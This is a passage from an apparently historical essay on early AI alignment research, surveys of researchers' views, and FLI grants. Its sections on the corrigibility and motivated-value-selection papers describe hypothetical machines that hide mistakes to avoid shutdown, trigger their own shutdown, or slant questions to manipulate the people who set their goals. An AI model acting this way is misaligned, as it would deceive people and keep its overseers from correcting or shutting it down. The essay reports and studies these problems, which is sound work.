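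Acceptance at a workshop is also a weaker endorsement than acceptance at the main conference, because workshops exist partly for discussing unfinished work and their organizers look for papers that fit the theme. At the Austin workshop, AAAI gave alignment researchers a place to present work on a subject that, according to Stuart Russell, his colleagues associated with science fiction. That matters, but it is not evidence that AAAI's members found the researchers' arguments convincing.

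### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studied how to make a machine accept correction in the simple case of a button meant to shut it down. Programmers can easily make a weak machine obey the button. The problem arises when a machine is capable enough to consider disabling the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building a second machine without one.

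In one model of a shutdown button, the machine acts once, the programmers choose whether to press the button, and the machine acts again. Its utility function gives it points for its normal work if nobody presses the button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The designer has to decide how many points a shutdown should be worth.

Suppose normal work earns 100 points and there is a 50 percent chance that the programmers will press the button. The machine can hide its mistakes, which lowers that chance to 10 percent, or misbehave on purpose, which raises it to 90 percent. Either trick takes effort, so normal work then earns only 95 points. These invented figures give the following expected scores.

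| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Hide mistakes | Misbehave on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

The machine leaves the programmers alone only if a shutdown earns it between about 89 and 101 points. At 20 points it does best by hiding its mistakes so that nobody switches it off, and at 200 it does best by behaving badly until somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that preventing a shutdown is worthwhile for the machine if the reward for being shut down is low enough, and causing one is worthwhile if the reward is high enough.

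The right shutdown payoff also changes over time. If the machine wins a lottery, it can achieve more through its normal work, so it now has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. Soares and colleagues adapted Armstrong's technique of utility indifference to address this. They added a correction to the shutdown payoff so that the machine always expects the same score whether or not anybody presses the button. Such a machine would not sacrifice any of its normal work to change the chance of being shut down.

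Unfortunately, the machine would not give up any utility to keep the shutdown button working either. Soares and colleagues gave the example of a machine that writes software to control heavy equipment on a construction site. Making the equipment stop when somebody presses the button takes a little extra effort, and the machine has no incentive to make it, because the correction compensates the machine for whatever it would lose in a bad shutdown.

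The correction can also make the machine press its own button. In another example, the machine earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails.

1. If the machine simply watches the coin, its expected score is 5.
2. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails.
3. The correction makes a shutdown worth whatever the machine expects to score when nobody presses the button. With the arm in place, nobody presses it only when the coin lands heads, so that score is 10.
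4. A shutdown is therefore worth 10 as well. The machine builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that shuts down when told to, has no reason to prevent or cause the order, builds only machines that also obey it, and otherwise does its normal work. They admitted they knew of no utility function that met all these conditions, "leaving this simple problem in corrigibility wide-open". Even "shut down" was hard to define, since a machine that immediately stops controlling a crane could endanger people nearby.

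They also rejected two obvious shortcuts. The first was to penalize the machine for deceiving people, which would give it a reason to look for forms of manipulation that the penalty did not cover. They compared this penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The second was to leave the machine uncertain about its goal so that it would learn from people. A machine told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfied them more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

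This counted against Ernest Davis's view that an off switch would be easy to build, since a machine that hides its mistakes can avoid being switched off without touching the switch. The paper also answered part of Ng's complaint by stating a problem precisely enough for other researchers to attempt. However, Ng wanted productive work, and Soares and colleagues had not solved the problem. They expected the eventual framework for corrigible machines to look nothing like theirs, so it was unclear whether solving the button problem would help with a real machine.

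### A learner that slants the question

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) is about machines that learn their values from people instead of having them programmed in. Armstrong argued that such a machine may have a motive to manipulate the learning process, because following its current values can conflict with acquiring new ones.

For example, a shopping robot whose goal is to save its owner money might save her $100 a month. She is about to decide whether to change its goal to buying organic food, which would reduce the saving to $40. If the robot asks her neutrally, there is a 50 percent chance that she will change the goal, so the expected saving is $70. If it asks whether she wants to waste money on fancy vegetables, the chance falls to 10 percent and the expected saving rises to $94. A robot that chooses between the two questions by its present goal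 will ask the slanted one.

Armstrong showed when this problem arises for some types of machine, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely. In the example, the robot could receive an extra 60 points whenever its owner changes its goal. It would then score 100 whatever she decided, so it would gain nothing by slanting the question.

The problem matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which the priorities document recommended, because a machine that learns values by watching people can also influence what they do while it watches. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the problem with the construction equipment, but the machine still acts as if it held false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles.

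### Trolleys, medicine and a robot that bumps into people

Most of the other people at the workshop were thinking about different machines. One attendee, who presented a paper by Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield, described the day in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015). Nearly all the talks on ethical dilemmas used the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five. Speakers asked whether it matters if a computer makes the choice, and whether a computer advising a person may lie about who is on the track. Michael and Susan Anderson discussed when a care robot should report that a patient is not taking medicine, and proposed training the robot on the decisions of a board of ethicists.

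Dennis, Fisher and Winfield used an ethical filter that removes unacceptable options before a robot chooses what to do. In Winfield's earlier work, a robot detects a person walking toward a hole. The filter rejects every action that would allow the fall, so the robot bumps into the person. The Liverpool team then used model checking, which examines every state a program can reach, to prove that the filter worked as the programmer intended.

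This filter resembles Weld and Etzioni's 1994 constraints. It is also the kind of added restraint that Soares and colleagues warned against, but their warning concerns machines that are capable enough to search for ways around a restraint and have a reason to do so. Winfield's robot does not search for ways around its filter, so a proof that the filter works is worth having. People at the workshop raised a similar doubt, asking whether a separate ethical layer would work in more complicated situations.

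The attendee briefly described the corrigibility paper as a study of a training problem in which a machine avoids situations where a human trainer would overrule it. The attendee did not mention superintelligence in the account, but did report that many researchers there favored machines that give every option a value and choose the one with the highest. MIRI's framework was therefore close to one many of the others preferred, and the shutdown problem was also relevant to their designs if those machines ever became capable enough.

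### An afternoon and evening at NIPS

In December the subject reached NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which drew almost 4,000 people to Montreal. *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016) explains that the conference's committee had revived longer events called symposia to cover big issues that might otherwise dominate the meeting. The committee chose "Algorithms Among Us", on the social effects of machine learning, as one of three. Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan organized it, and FLI co-sponsored it.

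The timetable in CSER's *Algorithms Among Us* gives a rough measure of how much of the symposium concerned alignment.

| Part of the program | Minutes | Main speakers and panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term economic, legal and data issues | 90 | Tom Dietterich, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ian Kerr, Cynthia Dwork |
| Whether, how and when human-level AI might arrive | 60 | Yann LeCun, Ng, Gary Marcus, Shane Legg, Dietterich |
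| Longer-term issues and research priorities | 120 | Bostrom, Percy Liang, LeCun, Ng, Dwork, Legg, Dietterich, Richard Mallah |

Alignment took up at most two of the symposium's four and a half hours, or 44 percent. The talk most clearly about alignment was Liang's, "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI", which lasted 20 minutes. According to Conn (2015), in *NIPS Symposium 2015*, the subjects the organizers advertised were privacy, military robotics, employment and liability.

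The best account of the discussion is *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* by Viktoriya Krakovna (2015), a co-founder of FLI who helped organize the event and so had an interest in its success. She reports that Ng moved his comparison from Mars to "overpopulation on Alpha Centauri". But in a clear change of emphasis from February, he also said that somebody should be working on long-term safety, even though it was not his cup of tea.

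Ng argued that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Shanahan replied that somebody who knows nothing about what happens after five years cannot rule out human-level AI in 20. The reply is correct, but it does not tell anyone what to work on. Legg, a founder of DeepMind, did suggest some topics:

- keeping a machine's goals stable
- making machines that people can interrupt
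- containing a machine while people test it
- turning thought experiments such as those in *Superintelligence* into formal problems

Being able to interrupt a machine is close to the shutdown problem from Austin, so at least one leader of a major laboratory considered that problem worth studying. Legg also thought AI safety was both "overblown and underemphasized", because the press made the danger sound imminent while the research problems received too little attention.

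Much of the lineup already had ties to FLI. Of the eight panelists who discussed research priorities, Bostrom, Dietterich and Liang held FLI grants and Mallah was an FLI volunteer. Weller, the moderator, also had a grant. LeCun, Ng, Dwork and Legg did not, so their presence is better evidence that the subject had become respectable. However, they could take part without doing any alignment research.

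The workshops continued in 2016. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI, Ethics and Society*, the second in the series at AAAI, took place in February. The University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which FLI helped fund, followed at IJCAI in July.

### Musk's $10 million

Elon Musk announced his donation to FLI on January 15, 2015, four days after the open letter appeared. According to CSER (2015), most of it would fund technical AI research and the rest would fund related work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI offered about $6 million in its first round of grants.

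Almost 300 teams and individuals applied. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *2015 Annual Report* (2016) says they requested $105 million in total. On July 1, FLI announced 37 winners. It has reported the total awarded as both $7.1 million and $6.5 million, but the grants listed in the annual report add up to $6.7 million, about 6 percent of the amount requested.

Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell, explains in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) that it added $1,186,000 to Musk's money because FLI had more good proposals than it could afford. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was one of the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy review the proposals. The extra money also made shorter projects easier to fund, because Musk's had to be spent evenly over three years.

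Open Philanthropy was pleased with the quality of the applications but had some reservations. It found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's poll of reviewers had suggested. Some applicants were unsure what research was eligible. FLI told finalists that requests for under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may have led some strong teams at leading institutions to withdraw. Deep learning, then the fastest-moving part of the field, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

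### What the 37 grants paid for

The grants fall into five groups, judging by the summaries in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

| Subject | Grants | Amount (millions) | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment in the strict sense | 5 | $0.89 | 13% |
| Building in ethical rules or keeping goals stable | 8 | $1.16 | 17% |
| Verification, robustness, security and transparency | 9 | $1.56 | 23% |
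| Policy, economics and forecasting | 11 | $2.65 | 40% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 | 7% |

Value alignment therefore received 13 percent of the money on a strict count, and about 30 percent if ethical rules and stable goals are included. Some projects are hard to classify. Liang's $255,160 grant is in the robustness group, but one of its aims was to deal with systems that pass their tests without capturing the human values behind the desired behavior. Counting it as value alignment would raise the strict share to 17 percent. The largest grant by far, $1.5 million, went to a policy research center led by Bostrom, so even the best-known advocate of alignment research received most of his funding for work other than technical alignment.

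The five grants in the strict group went to Russell, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano, Sotala and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI. Fallenstein's $250,000 was partly for better models of corrigible machines, the problem that the Austin paper had left open. Russell was the only one of the five with the standing of an AAAI president or a textbook author, and he had been calling for this research all along. Other established researchers mostly won grants for neighboring subjects.

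### Projects by Russell, Weld and Dietterich

Russell received $342,727, the largest award for a single research project, to develop machines that infer what people want by observing them. This is difficult because people have limited abilities. Russell wrote in his summary that our failure to cure cancer "shouldn't be taken as evidence that we don't really care about it", but a machine that assumed people always do what is best for them would conclude that we don't care. He also wanted to study how a machine should balance working out the right action against the need to act in time.

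Evans's project addressed the same weakness in inverse reinforcement learning. In his summary, he noted that people often plan routes less well than Google Maps does, procrastinate, and act on impulse. He planned to compare his algorithms' inferences about what people wanted with people's own judgments.

Dan Weld received $200,000 to study how to stop a machine from causing harm as a side effect of its task, a problem he had worked on with Oren Etzioni in 1994. He wanted people to be able to specify social norms that a machine could be trusted not to violate knowingly. The new project dealt with planning when the results of an action are uncertain, which the 1994 method could not handle. Weld had worked on value specification long before Musk offered to fund it, which suggests that the grant supported an existing interest.

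Dietterich had predicted in 2014 that grants would attract academics, and he won one himself for work on the "unknown unknowns" that he later discussed in his AAAI address. He wanted a system that first rules out actions that might be unsafe, then looks for the one with the highest utility among the rest. Like the self-driving car that he and Horvitz described, it would ask people for help when unsure. The project would make AI more reliable, but it is not alignment research in the strict sense because it assumes that the utility function is good.

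### Did the money change anyone's mind?

The large number of applicants shows that many researchers were willing to work on safety if somebody paid them, but it is much weaker evidence of what they believed. A researcher who thought superintelligence was absurd could honestly apply to study software verification, and one who already planned to study it could describe the work in FLI's terms. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found funding elsewhere.

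Grant summaries are also an unreliable guide to opinion, because applicants write them to win money. Bart Selman received $24,950 to study what computational complexity implies about superhuman machines. He wrote in his summary that there is "general consensus" that human-level AI will arrive within one or two decades, though in the technical version he limited this to a range of cognitive tasks. His colleagues' public statements show no such consensus. Walsh, for example, had estimated that AI that could threaten society was 30 or 40 years away.

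The winners' later work is a better test. Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) records that Russell and Evans had worked on improved methods of inverse reinforcement learning. Russell then founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with a further grant from Open Philanthropy. Its collaborators included Selman and Michael Wellman, who had both held FLI grants for other subjects, and Pieter Abbeel, who had developed apprenticeship learning with Ng. The center planned to study value alignment, among other topics. This is stronger evidence than the first grants because several established researchers had now attached their names to a center with a long-term purpose, though outside money again paid for it.

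FLI's grants for value alignment in the strict sense were small even by the standards of 2015. At the NIPS conference that December, a new nonprofit called OpenAI launched with $1 billion in pledges, more than 1,000 times the total of those grants. Krakovna reports that OpenAI aimed to keep AI beneficial but planned to concentrate on deep learning in its first few years.

Researchers are still working on the problem that Russell and Evans took up. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes algorithms that use demonstrations to learn how well an outcome satisfies each of several values and how much weight different people give each one. People still have to specify the relevant values in advance.

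## A survey of authors at the 2015 machine learning conferences

The people who signed the open letter, spoke at workshops or won grants had all chosen to get involved. To find out what other researchers thought, Katja Grace, who had written the reading-group notes on *Superintelligence*, ran a survey with four colleagues in 2016. They asked some of the researchers about Stuart Russell's argument about badly specified goals. Most of those who answered said it raised an important problem, but most also said that working on it was less valuable at that point than working on other problems in AI.

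### Who answered

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference. They contacted 1,634 authors in May and June 2016, and 352 (21 percent) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's content, so that people with strong views would not be more likely to take part. The survey was also short and confidential, and respondents were paid. Because it was confidential, a researcher who thought the subject silly could say so without the awkwardness of publicly refusing to sign a letter in favor of beneficial AI.

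Each person received a random selection of the questions. Grace and colleagues do not report how many saw the questions about Russell's argument. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports later rounds of the survey, lists 167 answers to a separate question on safety research in 2016. If about as many people answered the questions about Russell's argument, a result of 39 percent has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points.

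The 79 percent of authors who did not respond may have held different views. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of 399 non-respondents and called the differences in seniority and citations small. But the non-respondents had 65 percent more citations on average, and 11.1 years in the field against 8.6. The survey is therefore a better guide to ordinary researchers than to the field's leaders. Neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI, but the paper does not report whether they predicted views of Russell's argument.

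The researchers who ran the survey were not neutral either. FLI and Open Philanthropy helped fund the work, Owain Evans held an FLI grant for alignment research, and the acknowledgments thank Nick Bostrom for inspiring the project. However, the researchers published the questions and the full range of answers, so readers can check their interpretation of the results.

### What respondents read

AI Impacts, the research group through which Grace ran the survey, published the exact wording in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Respondents read an extract from Russell's 2014 comment on Edge, introduced as his summary of an argument for "why highly advanced AI might pose a risk". The extract included his two numbered problems, his warning about variables that the objective leaves out, and the comparison with King Midas. It omitted his proposal that the field should aim for provably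 aligned intelligence, so respondents were judging only the problem, not his plan for solving it.

They then answered three questions: whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on this problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard it is compared with those problems.

| Is it an important problem? | Value of working on it today | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
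| No, not a real problem: 11% | Much less valuable: 22% | Much easier: 7% |
| No, not an important problem: 19% | Less valuable: 41% | Easier: 19% |
| Yes, moderately important: 31% | As valuable as other problems: 28% | As hard as other problems: 42% |
| Yes, very important: 34% | More valuable: 7% | Harder: 23% |
| Yes, among the most important in the field: 5% | Much more valuable: 1.4% | Much harder: 10% |

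In all, 70 percent said yes to the first question, partly because three of the answer options began with "yes" and only two with "no". Someone with no firm opinion who picked the middle option counted as agreeing. If only the top two answers count, the share is 39 percent.

The low response rate also casts less doubt on the larger figure. If researchers who would say yes were twice as likely to take part as those who would say no, the true share saying yes would be 54 percent, still a majority. If the same were true of those who considered the problem very important or more, their true share would be only 24 percent.

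About a quarter of respondents thought value alignment was easier than other problems in AI. Ernest Davis had similarly argued that it should not be hard to make a machine ethical if it can understand ethics.

### Important, but less valuable to work on now

Seventy percent of respondents said the problem was at least moderately important, and 63 percent said work on it was less valuable than other work. These answers seem to conflict, but the percentages add up to 133, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 33 percent gave both answers.

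The two answers are compatible because the more important problem is not always the better one for a researcher to work on next. Suppose someone values a year's work on a problem by multiplying the problem's importance, scored out of 10, by the share of it that the work would solve. If alignment scores 10 but a year's work in 2016 would solve only a thousandth of it, that work scores 0.01. If speech recognition scores 3 and a year's work would solve a hundredth of it, that work scores 0.03, three times as much. Andrew Ng had reasoned in much the same way when he called work on evil AI unproductive.

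Respondents might also have expected alignment work to become easier later. Taken together, they gave a 50 percent chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A researcher who expected to wait that long could reasonably leave alignment to people who would know how those machines worked. Russell answered that nobody knew how long a solution would take.

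Grace and colleagues did not ask respondents to explain their rankings, so these are only possible reasons. The best clue comes from another question, about what people misunderstand when they worry about AI. According to AI Impacts, 74 respondents described a misunderstanding. The most common, given by 13, was that people underestimate how far away general AI is. Only two said people overestimate the distance. Five complained that people expect AI to go outside its programming, but Russell's argument does not require it to.

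### The effect of the comparison

Respondents appeared much more supportive of safety research when the same survey asked how much society should prioritize it. Forty-eight percent said more than at present, and only 12 percent said less. By comparison, about 8 percent had rated work on Russell's problem as more valuable than work on other problems.

The wording explains much of the gap. The question about society defined safety research broadly enough to include making algorithms easier to interpret, formally verifying software and studying policy. Respondents also had to compare the ideal level of effort with the current level, which was very low. A researcher who thought one in a hundred colleagues should study alignment, when hardly any did, would want more of it while still ranking it below most other work.

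The survey's forecasts show how strongly wording can affect even experts' answers. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but a different group, asked about automating every occupation, gave a 50 percent chance within 122 years. The two events are nearly the same, and if anything the second should come first. Grace and colleagues tried different wordings for their forecasting questions, but the published questionnaire has only one version of the questions about Russell. Nobody knows how the answers would have changed if, for example, the extract had not carried a famous textbook author's name.

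### Oren Etzioni's one-question poll

Etzioni, who in 2014 had argued that intelligence does not bring autonomy, ran a poll of his own in March 2016. AAAI sent it on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows. As AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records, it gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty Fellows replied, or 41 percent:

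- in the next 10 years: 0 percent
- in the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 percent
- in more than 25 years: 67.5 percent
- never: 25 percent

In September, Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that the 92.5 percent who chose one of the last two answers therefore did not see a threat.

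But Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. Dafoe and Russell replied that Russell was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni's reasoning therefore counted one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence as someone unworried by it. It would have counted Bostrom the same way, since he thought the experts in his own surveys put too little weight on late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that the same logic would justify ignoring climate change.

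They also cited the survey that Etzioni was disputing, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which included a question about harm. More than half of the respondents in its group of most-cited AI researchers gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. This figure is better evidence of perceived danger than a predicted date is, although it combines mild harm with catastrophe. The Grace survey separated the two, and its median answers were 10 percent for a bad outcome and 5 percent for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Allan Dafoe co-authored that survey, but the reply does not mention it, and the survey's results came out only the following year.

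In a response that November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said his article had offered unique data and that all three of them agreed that data was needed, but he did not explain how a question about dates could measure fear.

Dafoe and Russell noted that Etzioni's figures would support a very different headline, and the same is true of the Grace survey. The last two headlines in this table are invented.

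| Result | Headline |
|---|---|
| 92.5% of Fellows expect superintelligence in more than 25 years or never | "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" (Etzioni's article) |
| 75% of the same Fellows expect it at some point | "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable" (Dafoe and Russell's alternative) |
| 70% of conference authors say Russell's problem is at least moderately important | Most AI researchers back Russell's warning |
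| 63% of the same authors say work on it is less valuable than other work | Most AI researchers have better things to do |

None of the four summaries is fair by itself. "Inevitable" is too strong for a Fellow who only expects superintelligence one day, and Etzioni did not ask respondents about the claim in his headline. AI Impacts also went too far in describing "broad support" among researchers for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and most ranked work on Russell's problem below other work.

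Etzioni wrongly treated when AI would arrive and whether it would be dangerous as one question. In a 2017 discussion of the Grace survey, Slate Star Codex noted that earlier research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and thinking it risky.

### How the answers changed

Grace and her colleagues repeated the survey with authors from the same two conferences in 2022, and with authors from six publication venues in 2023. The response rate was 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023, but the 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents.

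| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 39% | 58% | 54% |
| It is harder or much harder than other problems | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| Society should prioritize safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Later respondents also placed more value on working on the problem. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), 27 percent considered it more valuable than other work, up from about 8 percent, and the share who considered it less valuable fell from 63 to 40 percent. The typical answer changed from "less valuable" to "as valuable as other problems". Respondents in 2023 still did not generally rank it above other work.

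The 2022 round closed in early August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot cannot explain the rise in concern about Russell's problem since 2016. Concern did not clearly grow in the year after the release either. The share of respondents who called the problem at least very important fell by four points, which could easily be chance. But Grace and colleagues report that the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

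The increase between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be chance unless very few people saw the questions, but it does not show that individual researchers changed their minds. The field had grown quickly, and newcomers may have held different views. AI Impacts also contacted people who had completed the 2016 survey to compare the same researchers' answers over time, but it did not report that comparison separately in its 2022 results.

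Even in 2023, researchers could take Russell's problem seriously without sharing the public's fears. In that round, 55 percent of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to a large extent or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Bart Selman and Eric Horvitz had taken a similar position in 2015, supporting the research while trying to calm the public.

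The 2023 answers appear to be the newest available on Russell's problem. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that she had run a fourth round in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon".

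## How the agendas were worded to meet objections

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey read the blunt version of Stuart Russell's argument, which he had posted as a comment on Edge. Two months later, Russell published a much milder text, the priorities document attached to FLI's open letter, with Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

Russell knew which objections to expect. In February 2014 he had told GiveWell that colleagues associated the subject with science fiction, took it as an attack on AI and had no technical framework for studying it. Others thought the danger too distant to matter. MIRI, which faced the same objections, had published its own agenda less than three weeks before the letter. The two texts recommend much the same research in very different language.

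### Four headings, used twice

The January 23, 2015 version of *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, begins with short-term research. It covers jobs and wages first, then law and ethics, then computer science. The section on long-term research starts at the bottom of the fifth page, three pages before the references.

They divide the computer science into four headings, then use the same four again for the long term.

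| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a self-driving car's software obeys certain rules | Proving the same of a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | A vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again | Aligning a powerful system's values with people's |
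| Security | Can outsiders tamper with it? | Flaws that let attackers into ordinary software | Containing a system that may itself misbehave |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Handing a vehicle back to its driver | A system that does not resist being shut down |

The difference between the first two headings matters most for value alignment. A proof about a machine shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the machine's behavior satisfies certain requirements. Even if the proof is flawless, the machine can still do the wrong thing, either because an assumption is false or because a requirement is wrong. Suppose engineers prove that a vacuum cleaner will collect ten units of dirt per shift, assuming that its sensor counts correctly. If the sensor counts each unit twice, the machine may stop at five. If the sensor works but the machine collects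 the same unit ten times, it meets the requirement and the floor is still dirty. No proof can rule out a wrong requirement, the three authors explain, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

The section on long-term validity treats value alignment as the same kind of mistake in a more powerful machine, where "failures of validity could carry correspondingly higher costs". A reader who accepts the vacuum cleaner example on page 4 has already accepted that this kind of mistake is possible when alignment comes up on page 6. This is a good answer to the complaint about science fiction, because alignment really is an extension of a common problem in software engineering, writing the wrong requirements.

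The parallel is weaker for control, because a car does not resist when its driver takes back the wheel. Long-term control concerns a machine that has a reason to resist, and research on returning control to drivers does not address that problem.

Superintelligence also comes last, and the word does not appear in the main text until the final topic under the final heading. The most alarming sentence there is a quotation from Eric Horvitz, whose plan for a long-running Stanford study of AI had asked whether superintelligent systems might "threaten humanity".

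### What changed between January and winter

FLI released the letter on January 11, but the oldest version of the document that seems to be available is dated twelve days later. A footnote mentions an "initial version", but no copy appears to survive online. One reference has an access date of November 27, 2014, so somebody was gathering material more than a month before the Puerto Rico conference. The document credits the conference's attendees with input, but nobody can now tell whether they influenced its structure or only its details.

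Later changes are easier to trace because *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* appeared in the Winter 2015 issue of *AI Magazine* and again in a copy its authors posted in February 2016.

| Passage | January 2015 | *AI Magazine*, Winter 2015 | Authors' copy, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "aligning" | In quotation marks | No quotation marks | In quotation marks |
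| Whom inverse reinforcement learning observes | An actor "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself" | A "rational or nearly rational actor" | As in the magazine |
| Why a literal version of the law is not enough | The law needs flexible, case-by-case application | Adds that people bring "background value systems that artificial agents may lack" | As in the magazine |
| Rutherford's remark about "moonshine" | Dates it to 1933 | Adds that Szilard thought of the chain reaction within 24 hours | As in the magazine |
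| Autonomous weapons | Asks whether they might cause accidental wars | Also asks whether "oppressors or terrorists" would favor them | As in the magazine |
| Last lines | Hope for AI "aligned with human interests" | Reject the label "anti-AI" | As in the magazine |

A copy editor probably removed the quotation marks around "aligning", so their absence doesn't necessarily mean the term had become accepted in under a year. The magazine also removed the marks around "cyberlaw", "containers" and "anti-AI", but kept them around real quotations such as "moonshine". The authors still used them for "aligning" in 2016. They may have been marking a borrowed word, since the sentence cites two MIRI papers.

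The new description of inverse reinforcement learning is a technical correction. The basic method assumes that the person observed already chooses well, but a reinforcement learner is still finding out what works, so it tries things it will later avoid. "Nearly rational" allows for small mistakes, but it makes what the machine can infer less precise. In the earlier example of the commuter, two choices of route showed that she would accept between 2 and 4 minutes of delay to avoid a busy junction. If the machine allows that each choice may have been up to 3 minutes worse for her than the alternative, the same choices show only that the figure lies between 1.4 and 5.5 minutes. A specialist would welcome the correction, but it would not have persuaded anyone who thought the subject was science fiction.

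The addition about law strengthens the argument more. If a rule bans dogs from restaurants, a sensible waiter still lets in a blind customer's guide dog and turns away a man with a pet wolf. A machine that applied the rule literally would do the reverse. The January version says only that laws need flexible application, while the later version explains that the flexibility comes from values the waiter already has. This is relevant to Ernest Davis's suggestion that people could simply instruct a machine to behave decently. The later version does not cite his review, which came out in print between the two versions, and the added clause leaves open whether a machine that learned those background values would act on them.

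Other edits were unrelated to skepticism about alignment. The revision dropped several technical suggestions, including one about using semantic networks to reason from past ethical cases, and these cuts are hard to explain as an effort to look more technical. It also sharpened the language about weapons, which are dangerous even without superintelligence.

They rewrote the ending completely. It now says that their agenda, "and the concerns that motivate it", have been called anti-AI, without naming anyone who made the charge, and that they "vigorously contest this characterization". They argue that AI can affect society more as it becomes more capable, so AI researchers have a duty to make the effect a good one. This is a reasonable defense of their motives, but they never explain what the concerns are. They also removed the phrase "aligned with human interests", which in January had presented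 alignment as an aim of the whole agenda.

### What stayed the same

The answer to the objection that human-level AI is too distant to worry about hardly changed in "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". The paper describes human-level AI as a goal of "some AI researchers" and argues that a "non-negligible probability" of their success is enough to justify safety research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Attributing the goal to researchers made the objection harder to press, because a skeptic who called such machines impossible would also be saying that some colleagues were working toward something unachievable.

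They also kept a long quotation from the 2009 AAAI panel, which begins with the panel's "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". That skepticism makes the panel's support for more research, later in the quotation, more persuasive.

However, the admission is incomplete. An ellipsis follows those words, where Horvitz and Selman had reported that the panel also doubted any large-scale loss of control. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quote the panel under the heading of control, so the omitted words are directly relevant. They may have left them out only to save space. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the panel, both gave feedback on the document, so they at least had a chance to object.

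### MIRI's bolder version

MIRI did much less to soften its language. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) put superintelligence, the subject most likely to embarrass a mainstream researcher, in the title of their agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The two agendas often make similar claims, but MIRI's makes them much more forcefully.

| Subject | Priorities document | MIRI's agenda |
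|---|---|---|
| Will machines match or exceed people? | A "non-negligible probability" | "It seems clear" that they one day will, barring catastrophe |
| Can people write their values down? | This "may not be practical" | "Implausible if not impossible" |
| Will a machine resist changes to its goal? | This "could become problematic" | Most goals give it reasons to "deceive or manipulate" people |
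| Can anyone make a machine accept correction? | Work on this "appears tractable and useful" | A formal account "remains elusive" |
| What happens if it goes wrong? | "Undesired consequences" | "Catastrophic damage" |

Soares and Fallenstein distinguish more clearly than the priorities document does between a system understanding its designers' values and caring about them. They imagine a superintelligent system that sets out to cure cancer and kidnaps people to experiment on. Its designers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", and the system may well work that out. But knowing this might not change its behavior, just as humans did not give up contraceptives after working out that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. Engineers therefore have to build a machine that both identifies the intended goal and pursues it.

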